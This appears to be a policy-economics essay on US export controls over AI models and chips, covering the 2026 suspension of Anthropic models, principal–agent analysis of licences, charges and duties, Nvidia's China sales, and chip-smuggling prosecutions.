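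Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone, including Americans. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent legal process, but said this order didn't meet that standard. The company understood the concern to be a *jailbreak*, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. It thought a narrow jailbreak didn't justify recalling a product that hundreds of millions of people could use.

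The department said much less in public. Its officials feared that military intelligence users in countries of concern could deploy the models, according to a copy of the letter that Reuters saw. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that the letter was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" and had not needed review by other agencies (S&P Global, 2026). An unnamed senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the concerns, according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026).

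Access returned in stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted more than 100 American institutions, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. "I have determined that appropriate safeguards are in place," he wrote, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Fable 5 stayed offline. On 30 June he announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July with a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also stops harmless requests more often.

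The two sides disagreed about k. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the software flaws that Fable 5 had found in Amazon's test. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese firm Moonshot. If so, that jailbreak gave China nothing it didn't already have. Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion, but others can repeat the test. The result doesn't settle the disagreement, because officials may have had other worries. According to Semafor, they were concerned that Mythos had gone to partners too close to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company. Tech Policy Press mentions a further report, based on a single source, that a China-linked group had obtained access and might distil the model.

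An all-or-nothing order may serve a state badly even when the state is right about the danger. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model has 1,000 customers. 950 are harmless and worth $100 each to the home state, and the other 50 each do it $3,000 of harm. Serving everyone loses the state $55,000, so a complete shutdown, which leaves it at zero, is better. If the provider could identify and exclude the 50, the state would gain $95,000. The list of approved institutions in the letter of 26 June was a crude way of separating the two groups, and it began with American institutions.

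### What it cost America's allies

Friendly countries therefore had to wait for access. Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026) reported that 200 institutions in 15 countries had been using an earlier version, Mythos Preview, to test for vulnerabilities. According to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026), the order cut off NATO and several European governments without notice, and when Britain asked for an exemption, it was told there was "zero chance". An ally has a negative ψ in the state's rule, so the order denied the United States a benefit whenever it kept the models from an ally's cyber defenders.

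The longer-term damage is to r. Foreign users who depend on an American model give the United States some leverage, but when it uses that leverage, they learn that depending on it is risky. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the order to satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny access to GPS in a crisis, and Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. Few countries can afford to build their own frontier models, but all of them can download Chinese ones. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* cites reports that these can do most of what Fable 5 does. Brookings pointed out that the US government had meanwhile been trying to persuade other countries to adopt American AI.

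The July reversal only partly fixed this. Anthropic planned to extend Mythos to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, but the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). An ally that builds its cyber defences on an American model now has to plan for the possibility of losing access to it.

### Stricter or laxer than the state

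Anthropic was stricter than its government in September 2025 and laxer in June 2026. Commercial interest could explain both positions. Its ban cost it a few hundred million dollars at most and made distillation harder, while the government's directive took its newest product away from every customer weeks after it filed to go public. Immediate revenue may not have been its main worry, because it was probably subsidising both models. It had more to lose if customers stopped seeing it as a reliable supplier. But sincere concern about China would also explain both positions, since the ban applied to customers controlled by countries like China and the directive mostly affected customers who weren't.

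OpenAI agreed to let the administration screen the users of its new model, which the government wanted but had not ordered (Ruwitch and Simon, 2026, *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model*). After the export ban on Anthropic's model two weeks earlier, this was probably the quickest way to a full release.

A provider has a commercial reason to be stricter than its state when customers from the rival state bring in little revenue and might copy its product. It has a reason to be laxer when a restriction would affect its main customers, or when, like Meta, it earns its money elsewhere and benefits from wide use of its models. Most of these cases fit that pattern.

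Anthropic's ban fits this explanation less well in one respect, because it covers all the company's models. A Chinese-owned retailer that wanted an old, cheap model to answer customers' questions would bring in some profit, and the model would contain little worth copying. The retailer could probably download an equally good Chinese model, so refusing it does almost nothing to protect Anthropic from competition. Anthropic may have chosen a single rule for every model only because it is simpler to run and easier to defend in Washington. If not, the refusal is some evidence that Anthropic objects to the customers themselves as well as to copying.

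## How a government can steer a firm

When the Commerce Department wanted to keep Anthropic's models from a few hostile users, it issued an order that shut out everyone. Governments have less drastic ways to change what a firm does. They can license some sales and refuse others, charge for each sale, pay the firm to do something else, or buy shares in it. Economists use the principal–agent model to compare these instruments, with the government as the principal and the firm as the agent.

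### Terms, acceptance and action

The model has three steps:

1. The government offers terms, which set out what the firm may sell, what it must do, and what it will pay or receive.
2. The firm accepts or refuses.
3. If it accepts, the firm acts, and the government collects or pays according to what it can observe.

Let a be the firm's action, c(a) what that action costs it, and t(a) what it expects to pay the government if it acts that way. As before, m is its margin on the sale. If the firm would get u by refusing, it accepts only if

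m − t(a) − c(a) ≥ u

This is the *participation constraint*: the deal has to be at least as good for the firm as walking away. If the government wants a particular action a*, the terms must also satisfy

m − t(a*) − c(a*) ≥ m − t(a) − c(a), for every other action a

The *incentive constraint* requires that, once the firm has accepted the terms, no other action would leave it better off than the one the government wants. The government looks for the terms it likes best among those that meet both constraints.

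In an invented variant of the worked sale, the chip sells for $30,000 and costs $10,000, so the margin is still $20,000. The government grants a licence on condition that American customers get their chips on time. The firm can spend $1,000 per exported chip on spare memory and testing capacity for its American orders, which cuts the chance that an American order is late from 30% to 10%. With no penalty, the firm keeps the $1,000. With a penalty of F for a late order, the expected cost is 1,000 + 0.1F if the firm spends the money and 0.3F if it doesn't, so it spends the money if F is at least $5,000. At that penalty it expects to make $20,000 − $1,000 − $500 = $18,500, which is well above zero, so it accepts the licence.

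The penalty is necessary because of *hidden action*, meaning effort by the agent that the principal can't observe. The government sees the late order but not the $1,000, and the order might be late because a memory supplier had a fire. Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979) is the classic analysis. If the agent dislikes risk, a penalty tied to results makes it pay for bad luck, and the principal has to compensate it for that or the agent won't take part. Both could do better if the effort were visible. Holmström also showed that an extra signal improves the contract whenever it reveals something about the agent's action that the result alone doesn't. The memory suppliers' delivery records would be such a signal, because the government could waive the penalty if they showed that every customer's memory was late. Effort against smuggling is a harder case, since officials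 may not see the result either.

*Hidden information* is what the agent knows and the principal doesn't, such as the firm's margin or what its Chinese customers would buy instead. Laboratory tests can easily check some of these facts, such as a chip's performance, but not the firm's margin. For the tests that the January 2026 rule requires, the Bureau of Industry and Security lets the laboratory, rather than the exporter, choose which chips in a batch to examine.

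### Five instruments

Suppose the government charges the firm a fixed sum for each sale. The firm sells if m is greater than the charge. A state that counts the whole margin (s = 1) wants the sale if m + r is greater than ψ·k, or in other words if m is greater than ψ·k − r. The two rules are therefore identical when

charge = ψ·k − r

This charge is the security externality with its sign reversed. In the worked sale at ψ = 2 it is $28,000, which is more than the $20,000 margin, so the sale does not go ahead.

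A 25% cut of the price is only $7,500, so the firm keeps $12,500 and still sells. The state loses $8,000, the same as without the cut, because the cut only moves money from the firm to the treasury, and the state already counted that money. A 25% cut would be the right charge for a state with a ψ of about 0.63, but that state would have accepted the sale anyway.

This is how the instruments compare on the same invented sale:

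| Instrument | Sale goes ahead? | Firm's payoff | State's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free licence | Yes | $20,000 | −$8,000 |
| Ban | No | $0 | $0 |
| Charge of $28,000 | No | $0 | $0 |
| 25% of the price | Yes | $12,500 | −$8,000 |
| Contract paying $21,000 not to sell | No | $21,000 | $0 |
| State owns 10% of the shares | Yes | $20,000 | −$8,000 |

The ban and the $28,000 charge both stop the first sale, but their results can differ when only the firm knows its margins. Suppose a second Chinese buyer will pay more, so that the firm's margin is $40,000, while r and k are the same. The state would gain $12,000 from that sale. Banning both sales gains it nothing, and granting free licences for both gains it $4,000. Under the charge, the firm uses what it knows about its margins to drop the first sale and make the second, so the state gains the full $12,000. Officials could get the same result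 with licences only if they knew both margins, and a firm that wants a licence has a reason to exaggerate its margins.

The weakness of a charge is that officials have to know k. They also need different charges for buyers as different as a shopping site and a missile designer. A licence suits that problem better, because officials look at the buyer before they decide. A charge also doesn't fix the number of chips that leave the country. If the danger rises steeply once the rival has enough chips for some purpose, a cap on quantity, such as the 50% limit in the January rule, is safer.

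Bans need the least information and are the easiest to explain, but the state gives up every sale worth making. They also can't bring about sales that the state wants and the firm doesn't. In the earlier example of a friendly country, the sale lost the firm $1,000 and added $4,000 to the home state's capability. The formula for the charge gives −$4,000, which is a subsidy of $4,000, though any subsidy above $1,000 is enough to persuade the firm.

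Paying a firm not to sell to a rival is a worse idea than the table suggests. The firm could collect the money by threatening sales it never meant to make, and the payment would have to rise whenever the rival offered more. A government that is a large customer can instead make its orders conditional on the firm's conduct abroad. That gives it some influence over companies that depend on public contracts, but probably little over Nvidia, which sells mainly to cloud companies and AI laboratories.

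Buying shares in a firm can change the state's decisions more than the firm's. In the earlier example of foreign ownership, the state valued 44% of the margin (s = 0.44) and its break-even ψ was 0.72. If it bought 10% of the firm's shares from foreigners, s would rise to 0.52 and the break-even ψ to 0.83, so the state would approve sales that it used to refuse. The firm's own rule would change only if the government persuaded other shareholders to give up profit, which a 10% holder can't force them to do. *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026) reports that President Trump said in December 2026 that he had thought about taking a stake in Nvidia. Such a stake would give the government more of the profit from selling to China without giving it much more say over whether to sell.

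### The 15% that Nvidia didn't pay

The United States has twice tried a *revenue share*, in which a government takes a cut of export sales in return for permission to sell. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to hand over 15% of their revenue from chip sales to China as part of a deal to secure export licences, according to the Associated Press' *Sales of a powerful Nvidia AI chip to China gets the greenlight* (2026). The deal covered Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308.

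Nvidia never paid the US government the 15% of its H20 sales to China that their deal called for. Its general counsel, Timothy Teter, told two House committees under oath in December 2026 that the administration had expressed an "expectation" of payment and that he had refused because "there's no regulation, no statute", according to Gooding, in *Trump Named 8 Times in Nvidia Testimony*. Nvidia sold about $50 million worth of H20s to China in the quarter after the deal, so the unpaid share for that quarter was roughly $7.5 million. Teter spoke only for Nvidia, and AMD may have acted differently.

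Teter gave two legal objections. The Export Control Reform Act, the basis of the licensing system, doesn't let the government charge a fee for considering a licence. The Constitution also provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The American government therefore can't impose the charge for a security externality in the formula above, through either a licence fee or a tax, although it can take the much harsher step of banning the export.

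### The 25% import duty

President Trump announced a 25% payment on H200 sales in December 2025, and the administration then found a legal form for it. On 14 January 2026 he signed *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products*, a proclamation that puts a 25% duty on imports of certain advanced chips. It relies on section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the President restrict imports that threaten national security. A White House fact sheet named the H200 and AMD's MI325X as the main targets, according to Supply Chain Dive.

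The United States uses a duty on imports to collect money on chip exports to China. *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), a client note from the law firm Covington, explains how this duty works with the licensing rule. If Nvidia applies to ship the H200 straight from Taiwan to China, the licensing office still starts from a presumption of denial. It reviews applications case by case only for exports from the United States, after testing in an American laboratory. The chip therefore has to enter the country first, and the 25% duty is presumably due when it does.

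American buyers are mostly exempt, because the duty doesn't apply to chips for data centres, research, start-ups or public bodies in the United States, among other uses. The proclamation also rules out *drawback*, the refund that importers can normally claim when they re-export goods. The duty is therefore close to a charge on chips that pass through the United States on their way to other countries.

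The proclamation gives a different official reason for the duty, which is America's dependence on foreign factories. It states that the country fully manufactures only about 10% of the chips it requires, and that the duty will encourage domestic production. But the duty exempts most American uses, so it gives American buyers little reason to switch to American-made chips. The proclamation makes more sense as a way to carry out the December announcement.

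It is uncertain whether the 25% duty gets round the constitutional ban on export taxes. BigGo Finance's *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (2026) reports that Huang described the 25% to the House committees as a licensing fee for inspecting the technology. That description may not help the government, because a genuine fee has to match the service the exporter receives. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exports for this reason, since the charge rose with the value of the cargo. A quarter of the reported H200 price of $27,000 is $6,750, and it is hard to believe that testing a sample of chips costs that much. The government's better argument is that the duty falls on an import, whatever happens to the chip afterwards. A challenger would have to persuade a court to consider the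 duty and the testing rule together. Nvidia is the obvious challenger, but it has little reason to sue because it might lose its licences if it won.

The duty had probably raised almost nothing by July 2026, when Kessler called the quantity of H200s shipped "trivial", according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026). A quarter of the $2.4 billion that Nvidia earned from licensed chips in the three months to October would be $600 million. The true figure could be lower, because the duty is charged on the value declared at the border, which may be less than the Chinese customer pays. It could also be higher, because the duty is due on entry and so would also have applied to tested chips still in Hong Kong. Even $600 million is less than 0.05 per cent of three months of federal revenue.

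### Bargaining over the rate

Huang told the committees that President Trump opened at 50%, Huang suggested 15%, and Trump settled on 25%, which Huang accepted. In Teter's account, Trump was "casting around", asking what would happen to the business if he added 5, 10, 15 or 25%, and Huang's role was to explain the commercial effects.

In the model's terms, the President was trying to find Nvidia's participation constraint, the largest share it would give up and still sell, by asking Nvidia. Huang said that a 50% share would make it very difficult to earn a profit, as BigGo Finance reports. Nvidia's accounts cast some doubt on this. If its overall gross margin of about 75% applies to the H200, Nvidia could give up half the price and still have about a quarter of it left to cover research and overheads. The H200 may have a lower margin in China, or Huang may have understated what Nvidia could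 afford in order to bargain for a smaller share.

Nvidia has a more respectable reason to resist a high rate, because the government can withdraw permission to export. Suppose the firm spends $10,000 to make the hypothetical $30,000 chip for China and loses all of it if the government withdraws permission before delivery. With no revenue share, the chip is worth making as long as the chance of a reversal is below 67%. A 25% share lowers that limit to 56%, and a 50% share lowers it to 33%. After the reversals of 2025, a one-in-three chance would have seemed plausible. Nvidia wrote down $400 million of excess H200 stock in the quarter to July 2026, according to BigGo Finance, although China's own restrictions were part of the reason.

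Huang said Nvidia would pay the charge if the rule went through proper procedures and applied to the whole industry. A profit-seeking firm should want an industry-wide charge, since one that AMD also pays drives fewer customers to AMD. Cameron reports that Huang also told the committees Nvidia would "of course comply" with a 25% fee on its more advanced Blackwell chips. A charge meant to cover the security externality ought to be a higher share of the price for the more dangerous chip, but a flat 25% is the same share for both.

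### A government that earns from each sale

Critics object to the 15% deal itself as well as its rate. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House's China committee, said of it that "we shouldn't be gambling with our national security to raise revenue". He worries that a government paid for each sale will come to want sales and so judge the danger less strictly.

At s = 1, a revenue share shouldn't change the state's decision, because the state already counts all of the firm's profit. The share matters when s is lower. In the invented sale with s = 0.5 and ψ = 1, the state loses $3,000 without a revenue share. If 25% of the price goes to the treasury, the state gains $750 and approves the sale. This decision isn't corrupt, because the state is recovering part of the profit that would have gone to people it doesn't count.

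The objection is stronger against an office that ignores Nvidia's profit and counts only what reaches the treasury. With a ψ of 0.5, such an office would refuse the sale without a share, because $2,000 − $7,500 is a loss of $5,500. The $7,500 payment turns that loss into a gain of $2,000, even though the chip is as useful to China as it was before.

The evidence on whether this has happened in Washington is mixed. The sums so far are too small to tempt a treasury, but they could grow. Huang put the Chinese market that Nvidia has left behind at about $100 billion a year, and 25% of that would be $25 billion. On the other side, officials licensed only about 879,000 AI chips for China, 26% of the 3.4 million that applicants had asked to sell, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The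 administration also tightened the controls with its November 2026 rule on foreign data centres. Those data centres could offer Chinese companies better chips than the H200, which is reason enough to restrict them, although doing so also loses the government no duty, since a chip shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia never enters the United States.

The administration gives reasons for the sales besides revenue. Trump said that the H200 policy would "support American Jobs, strengthen U.S. Manufacturing, and benefit American Taxpayers" (quoted in Boak, 2025, *Trump says he’ll allow Nvidia to sell advanced chips to ‘approved customers’*). Kessler said in a Bureau of Industry and Security statement that selling the H200 "under controlled conditions will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The policy did not cover Nvidia's best chips, the Blackwell and Rubin families.

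In terms of the state's rule, the defence is that r is large, that k is modest because the H200 isn't the best chip, and that the licence conditions reduce k further. In the worked sale, an r above $10,000 is enough even at ψ = 2, with or without a revenue share, so the 25% needs a separate justification. One possible justification is that permission to sell in a closed market is worth a lot of money, and the public, which grants it, might as well get something in return, as it does when the government auctions radio spectrum. Huang called access to China "a big gift". This is a decent argument for charging Nvidia once officials have decided that the sale is safe, but it doesn't help them decide whether the sale is safe.

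### Norris's five factors

The political scientist William Norris drops the assumption, made so far, that the government is a single principal with clear aims. In *Chinese Economic Statecraft* (2016), he starts from the fact that companies, not states, carry out most international business, and asks when a state can get them to serve its strategy. The book applies principal–agent theory to Chinese state oil companies, trade with Taiwan and sovereign wealth funds. Norris also thinks the framework applies to countries with quite different economies, according to Verma's *Book Review* (2016), so it is fair to try it on the United States.

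Norris names five factors. Zhang explains in another review that the two main ones are market structure and state unity. The other three modify their effect. The scores below are rough judgments about Washington and Nvidia in 2025 and 2026.

| Factor | What makes control easier | Washington and Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Market structure | A few firms to watch | Favourable |
| State unity | Officials who want the same thing | Poor |
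| Goal compatibility | A firm that already wants what the state wants | Mixed |
| Reporting relationship | A firm that answers directly to the state | Weak |
| Relative resources | A state with more money and expertise than the firm | Depends on the office |

The structure of the chip market makes it easier for officials to know what America is selling. Two companies, Nvidia and AMD, design the American chips at issue, and TSMC makes nearly all of them.

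The US government is divided over chip exports to China. One department approved licences for chip sales to Alibaba and Tencent, although the Department of War lists both as Chinese military companies. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, made this public by using a power in the export control law to publish the licence data, even though the administration is also Republican. He and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House's China committee, want Congress to pass export control legislation before the end of the year, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). Meanwhile, the President was negotiating the terms with Huang in person. When officials disagree like this, a firm can look for the one who most favours its proposal.

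Nvidia and the President have shared a goal for the H200 since December 2025, but the two chairmen disagree with it. Nvidia still differs with the President over Blackwells. Huang testified that selling them to China would be good for America, but the administration doesn't allow it.

Nvidia's reporting relationship with the government is limited. No ministry appoints its chief executive, and the firm reports to the licensing bureau mainly on what it wants to export. Congress can question its executives under oath, but testimony provides limited information; by the chairmen's count, Huang said "I do not recall" 138 times.

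Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for its latest quarter, more than $1.2 billion a day. The licensing bureau has a yearly budget in the low hundreds of millions of dollars and has to judge chips that Nvidia's engineers understand far better. But the United States as a whole has courts, customs officers and prosecutors, which no company can match.

Norris's theory suggests that Washington should have trouble controlling Nvidia, because the state is divided, the goals are mixed and the reporting line is weak. Yet Nvidia stopped selling the A800, the H800 and the H20 when the government told it to, and it didn't sell the B30A when the White House refused permission. Washington couldn't, however, keep to one policy long enough to steer the firm in a particular direction. The President also wanted the 15% share, but it failed because he had only asked for it. The 25% share is backed by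 a customs duty. Legal force seems to have mattered more than any of the five factors, unless it counts as part of the reporting relationship.

The theory also treats control as something a state either has or lacks. Krapels (2017), in a review of *Chinese Economic Statecraft*, notes that Norris admits control varies along a spectrum and simplifies to keep the model manageable. The five factors have no common scale, so the theory can't be used to calculate how much disunity cancels out a favourable market. The factors also affect one another. Zhang asks why a state that finds its firms hard to monitor doesn't just create a few large state-owned ones, which would make market structure a result of state control as well as a cause of it.

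Control is the hardest thing to measure. Verma complains that Norris's evidence of state control over China's largest oil company in Sudan is circumstantial. The company did what the state wanted, but that doesn't prove that the state made it do so. Nvidia's H200 sales raise the same problem. Both Nvidia and the President wanted them, so they would look the same whichever of the two was steering. The dispute over the 15% is more informative, because the firm and the administration clearly wanted different things, and on that occasion the firm got its way.

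## Diverted chips and the limits of oversight

The US government can count the H200s that Nvidia ships to China, but it can't easily see how carefully Nvidia checked a cloud company in Singapore before filling its order. The export controls depend on these checks because buyers in other countries may pass their chips on to China. In the principal–agent model, the firm's effort in checking customers is a hidden action, so the government has to give the firm an incentive to check carefully.

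### When checking pays

Thorough checks, such as inspections and record-keeping, cost the firm C, and it also loses a margin M on the sales it then refuses. A customer diverts the chips with probability p1 without the checks and p0 with them. If diversion happens, the government detects it with probability d and fines the firm F.

A firm that doesn't check expects to pay d·F·p1. A firm that checks gives up C + M and still expects to pay d·F·p0, because some customers will deceive it. A profit-maximizing firm therefore checks thoroughly only if

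C + M ≤ d·F·(p1 − p0)

As an invented example, suppose the checks cost $10 million and the refused sales would have earned $40 million, so complying costs the firm $50 million. The checks cut the chance of diversion from 0.30 to 0.05, a reduction of 0.25. If the government detects one diversion in five, the penalty must be at least $50 million / (0.2 × 0.25) = $1 billion to make complying worthwhile for the firm. If it detects four in five, $250 million is enough, so better tracking can substitute for higher fines.

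| Chance of detection (d) | Penalty needed | Penalty needed if other buyers take the refused chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $2 billion | $400 million |
| 0.2 | $1 billion | $200 million |
| 0.8 | $250 million | $50 million |

The last column describes a shortage, when the next customer in the queue takes the chips and M falls to about zero. Nvidia has sold nearly everything it could make for much of the time since 2023, so turning away a suspect customer should have cost it little. If its checks were still weak, it probably either expected almost no penalty or valued fast-growing customers for their future orders.

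The US Export Control Reform Act of 2018 limits the civil fine, F, to twice the value of the transaction or about $300,000, whichever is greater. For every $100 of a large sale, a firm with a gross margin of 75% earns $75 and risks a fine of up to $200. If the sale is certain to end in diversion and no other buyer wants the chips, the fine alone deters the firm only if the chance of detection, d, is above 37.5%.

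The government can also revoke a firm's export rights, but it would struggle to do this to Nvidia. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026), an essay on the firm's history, notes that the administration wants to export complete American AI systems, and that for most buyers those systems begin with Nvidia's chips. The essay concludes that a government so dependent on one company is poorly placed to police it.

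The penalty also depends on what the firm knew. A firm can plead ignorance if it asks no questions, but investigating a customer may reveal something that makes the next sale illegal. The American export regulations are meant to close this gap by treating awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge of it. Officials may infer that awareness when someone has deliberately avoided the facts.

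A government could go further and excuse any firm that checked properly and was still deceived. In the example, the penalty needed at d = 0.2 would then fall from $1 billion to $833 million, because a firm that checked would no longer expect any penalty. But officials would have to verify the checks, which they already had trouble doing.

### How many chips reach China illegally

The most detailed public estimate of chip smuggling into China is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). It estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled in by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure would be about a third of China's total AI compute, and three-quarters of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026.

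Epoch AI combined two estimates to reach this figure. For the first, it added up the chips described in indictments and news reports as diverted or missing, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted the total for false allegations and unnoticed cases, which gave a median of 530,000. For the second, it estimated the number of dealers in China and how much each one sells, which gave 700,000.

The first method requires a value for the share of diversion that is detected. Epoch AI used a median of 25%, with a range from 10% to 80%, based partly on analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. If d were 25% in the invented example, the penalty would have to reach $800 million. But Epoch AI counts a diversion as detected when anyone alleges it in public, and many such allegations never lead to a penalty for the chipmaker, so the d that Nvidia faces is probably lower.

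Other estimates are similar, but they are partly based on one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk built a later estimate on that one, and Epoch AI took much of its resale method from it. The documented cases are also limited as evidence, because two of them, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for about nine-tenths of the compute in Epoch AI's list of diversions.

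Trade statistics provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though customs records also differ for innocent reasons, such as how each country records goods that pass through a third place. C4ADS (2026), a research group that studies illicit trade, concluded from Chinese government records and company data that restricted Nvidia chips were likely reaching Chinese users, including universities.

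Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can cost 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Buyers would have little reason to pay that much if Chinese chips were nearly as good, so the premium counts against Huang's premise that China already has enough compute. But the volume of smuggling partly supports him, because if a Chinese buyer can get the same chip illegally at a higher price, a legal sale adds less to China's capability than the chip's full value.

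### The Super Micro prosecution

Super Micro, a Californian company, builds Nvidia's chips into servers. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged Wally Liaw, one of its co-founders, and two other men over a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion worth of the company's servers to China. One of the other two, a contractor, pleaded guilty to four counts in October, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw is awaiting trial and denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026).

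The $2.5 billion figure is the value of the servers sent to an intermediary company. According to Epoch AI, the March indictment explicitly states only that $510 million worth reached China, though other passages imply that most of the servers did.

On 8 December 2026, prosecutors added a Chinese businessman, Shuwei Shao, to the case. They allege that the defendants diverted servers to China partly on behalf of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, and its customers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment* (2026). The alleged customers include a conglomerate with ties to the Chinese military. If prosecutors prove that, officials will have a reason to use a higher k for diverted chips than for chips sold to a shopping site.

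The new indictment also alleges that Super Micro put a compliance hold on Megaspeed in late February 2025 but that Liaw kept obtaining servers for it, according to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026). Super Micro says that the defendants broke its policies and that it is cooperating with the investigation.

If the allegation is true, the checking condition is too simple, because it treats the firm as one decision-maker when a firm is also a principal with agents of its own. An executive who brings in a large order gets the credit for it, while the company bears most of the penalty. More inspectors wouldn't reduce p0 much if a senior person could overrule or avoid them. Prison sentences help because they fall on the person who made the decision.

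Prosecutors have brought other cases. In October 2026 they charged the owner of a Californian technology company with smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). These cases raise d for smugglers but do less to change Nvidia's incentives, because the defendants were further down the supply chain.

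### Megaspeed

Megaspeed's assets rose from $32.9 million in 2023 to $2.98 billion in 2024, according to company records cited by Tatlow (2026) in *The Nvidia 'spy' was real, but China export controls are realer*. By November 2025 the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion, according to a Bloomberg investigation that Epoch AI used. Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

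The 50,000 missing chips weren't necessarily diverted. Some may have been in storage or on their way to a data centre, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none reached China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says that its business is lawful and that it will cooperate with American investigators.

Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, about four months after Super Micro's hold. Huang told senators that the decision followed inspections of Megaspeed's data centres. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he said Megaspeed had seemed unwilling to let Nvidia examine some of the equipment there. This is evidence that Nvidia did inspect its customer and acted on the results. But Megaspeed had received a large number of chips by then, and the ninety-fold growth of its assets in a year might have justified an earlier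 inspection.

Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive matters because a chief executive with a personal tie to a customer has a conflict of interest when his staff decide whether to keep supplying it. Huang told the senators that he hadn't volunteered the relationship to Nvidia's board. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *Nvidia CEO under growing scrutiny amid reported ties to Chinese spy*, newspapers also reported that Chinese intelligence had recruited the executive to persuade Huang to lobby for chip exports. The Chinese government denies this. Huang says he didn't believe she was a spy and never gave her confidential information. Nvidia had earlier described her as an ordinary business contact. The December indictment doesn't name her or accuse her of anything.

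There is no public evidence that the relationship delayed Nvidia's checks, and the firm cut Megaspeed off. But a board can't reassign a decision if it doesn't know that the person making it has a conflict of interest.

### What Huang told the senators

On 3 December 2026, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (quoted in Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He also said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them or would.

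The second statement could be true of a careful firm or a careless one, because a firm that never inspects its customers will seldom believe that any of them is diverting chips. In the model, the government wants to know how much effort the firm made, but Huang's statement was about what the firm believed at the time of sale.

When Senator Andy Kim asked about Nvidia's oversight of companies that rent out its chips, Huang said of the end users that "obviously they're not my customers". His defence on this point was reasonable, because Nvidia sells many of its chips to server makers, which sell servers to cloud companies, which rent them to others. Every firm in such a chain has its own checking condition, and each can leave the checking to the next. But Nvidia may be the only one with enough power over all the others to demand information from them, since a server maker that loses its supply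 of Nvidia chips loses most of its AI business.

The senators weren't satisfied. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut". Katie Britt thought Huang's mistakes reflected arrogance rather than naivety. Pete Ricketts told him, "I don't believe a single word that you say", and called for subpoenas for Nvidia's directors. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, accused Huang of lying about diversion. He replied, "It was not a lie", explaining that he had believed Megaspeed wasn't diverting chips. Warren also asked why the government had let Nvidia put profit ahead of security (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

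A Justice Department official said the same day that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. A penalty that officials have no grounds to impose adds nothing to d·F in the condition. The actual harm to Nvidia has been a damaging scandal and the threat of stricter laws.

### Finding out where a chip is

The proposed Chip Security Act, which Congress may attach to the annual defence bill, would raise d by requiring a "chip security mechanism" for exported advanced chips. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department a year to impose the requirement. The mechanism must allow reliable verification of whether a chip has been illegally diverted, as far as is practicable with existing techniques.

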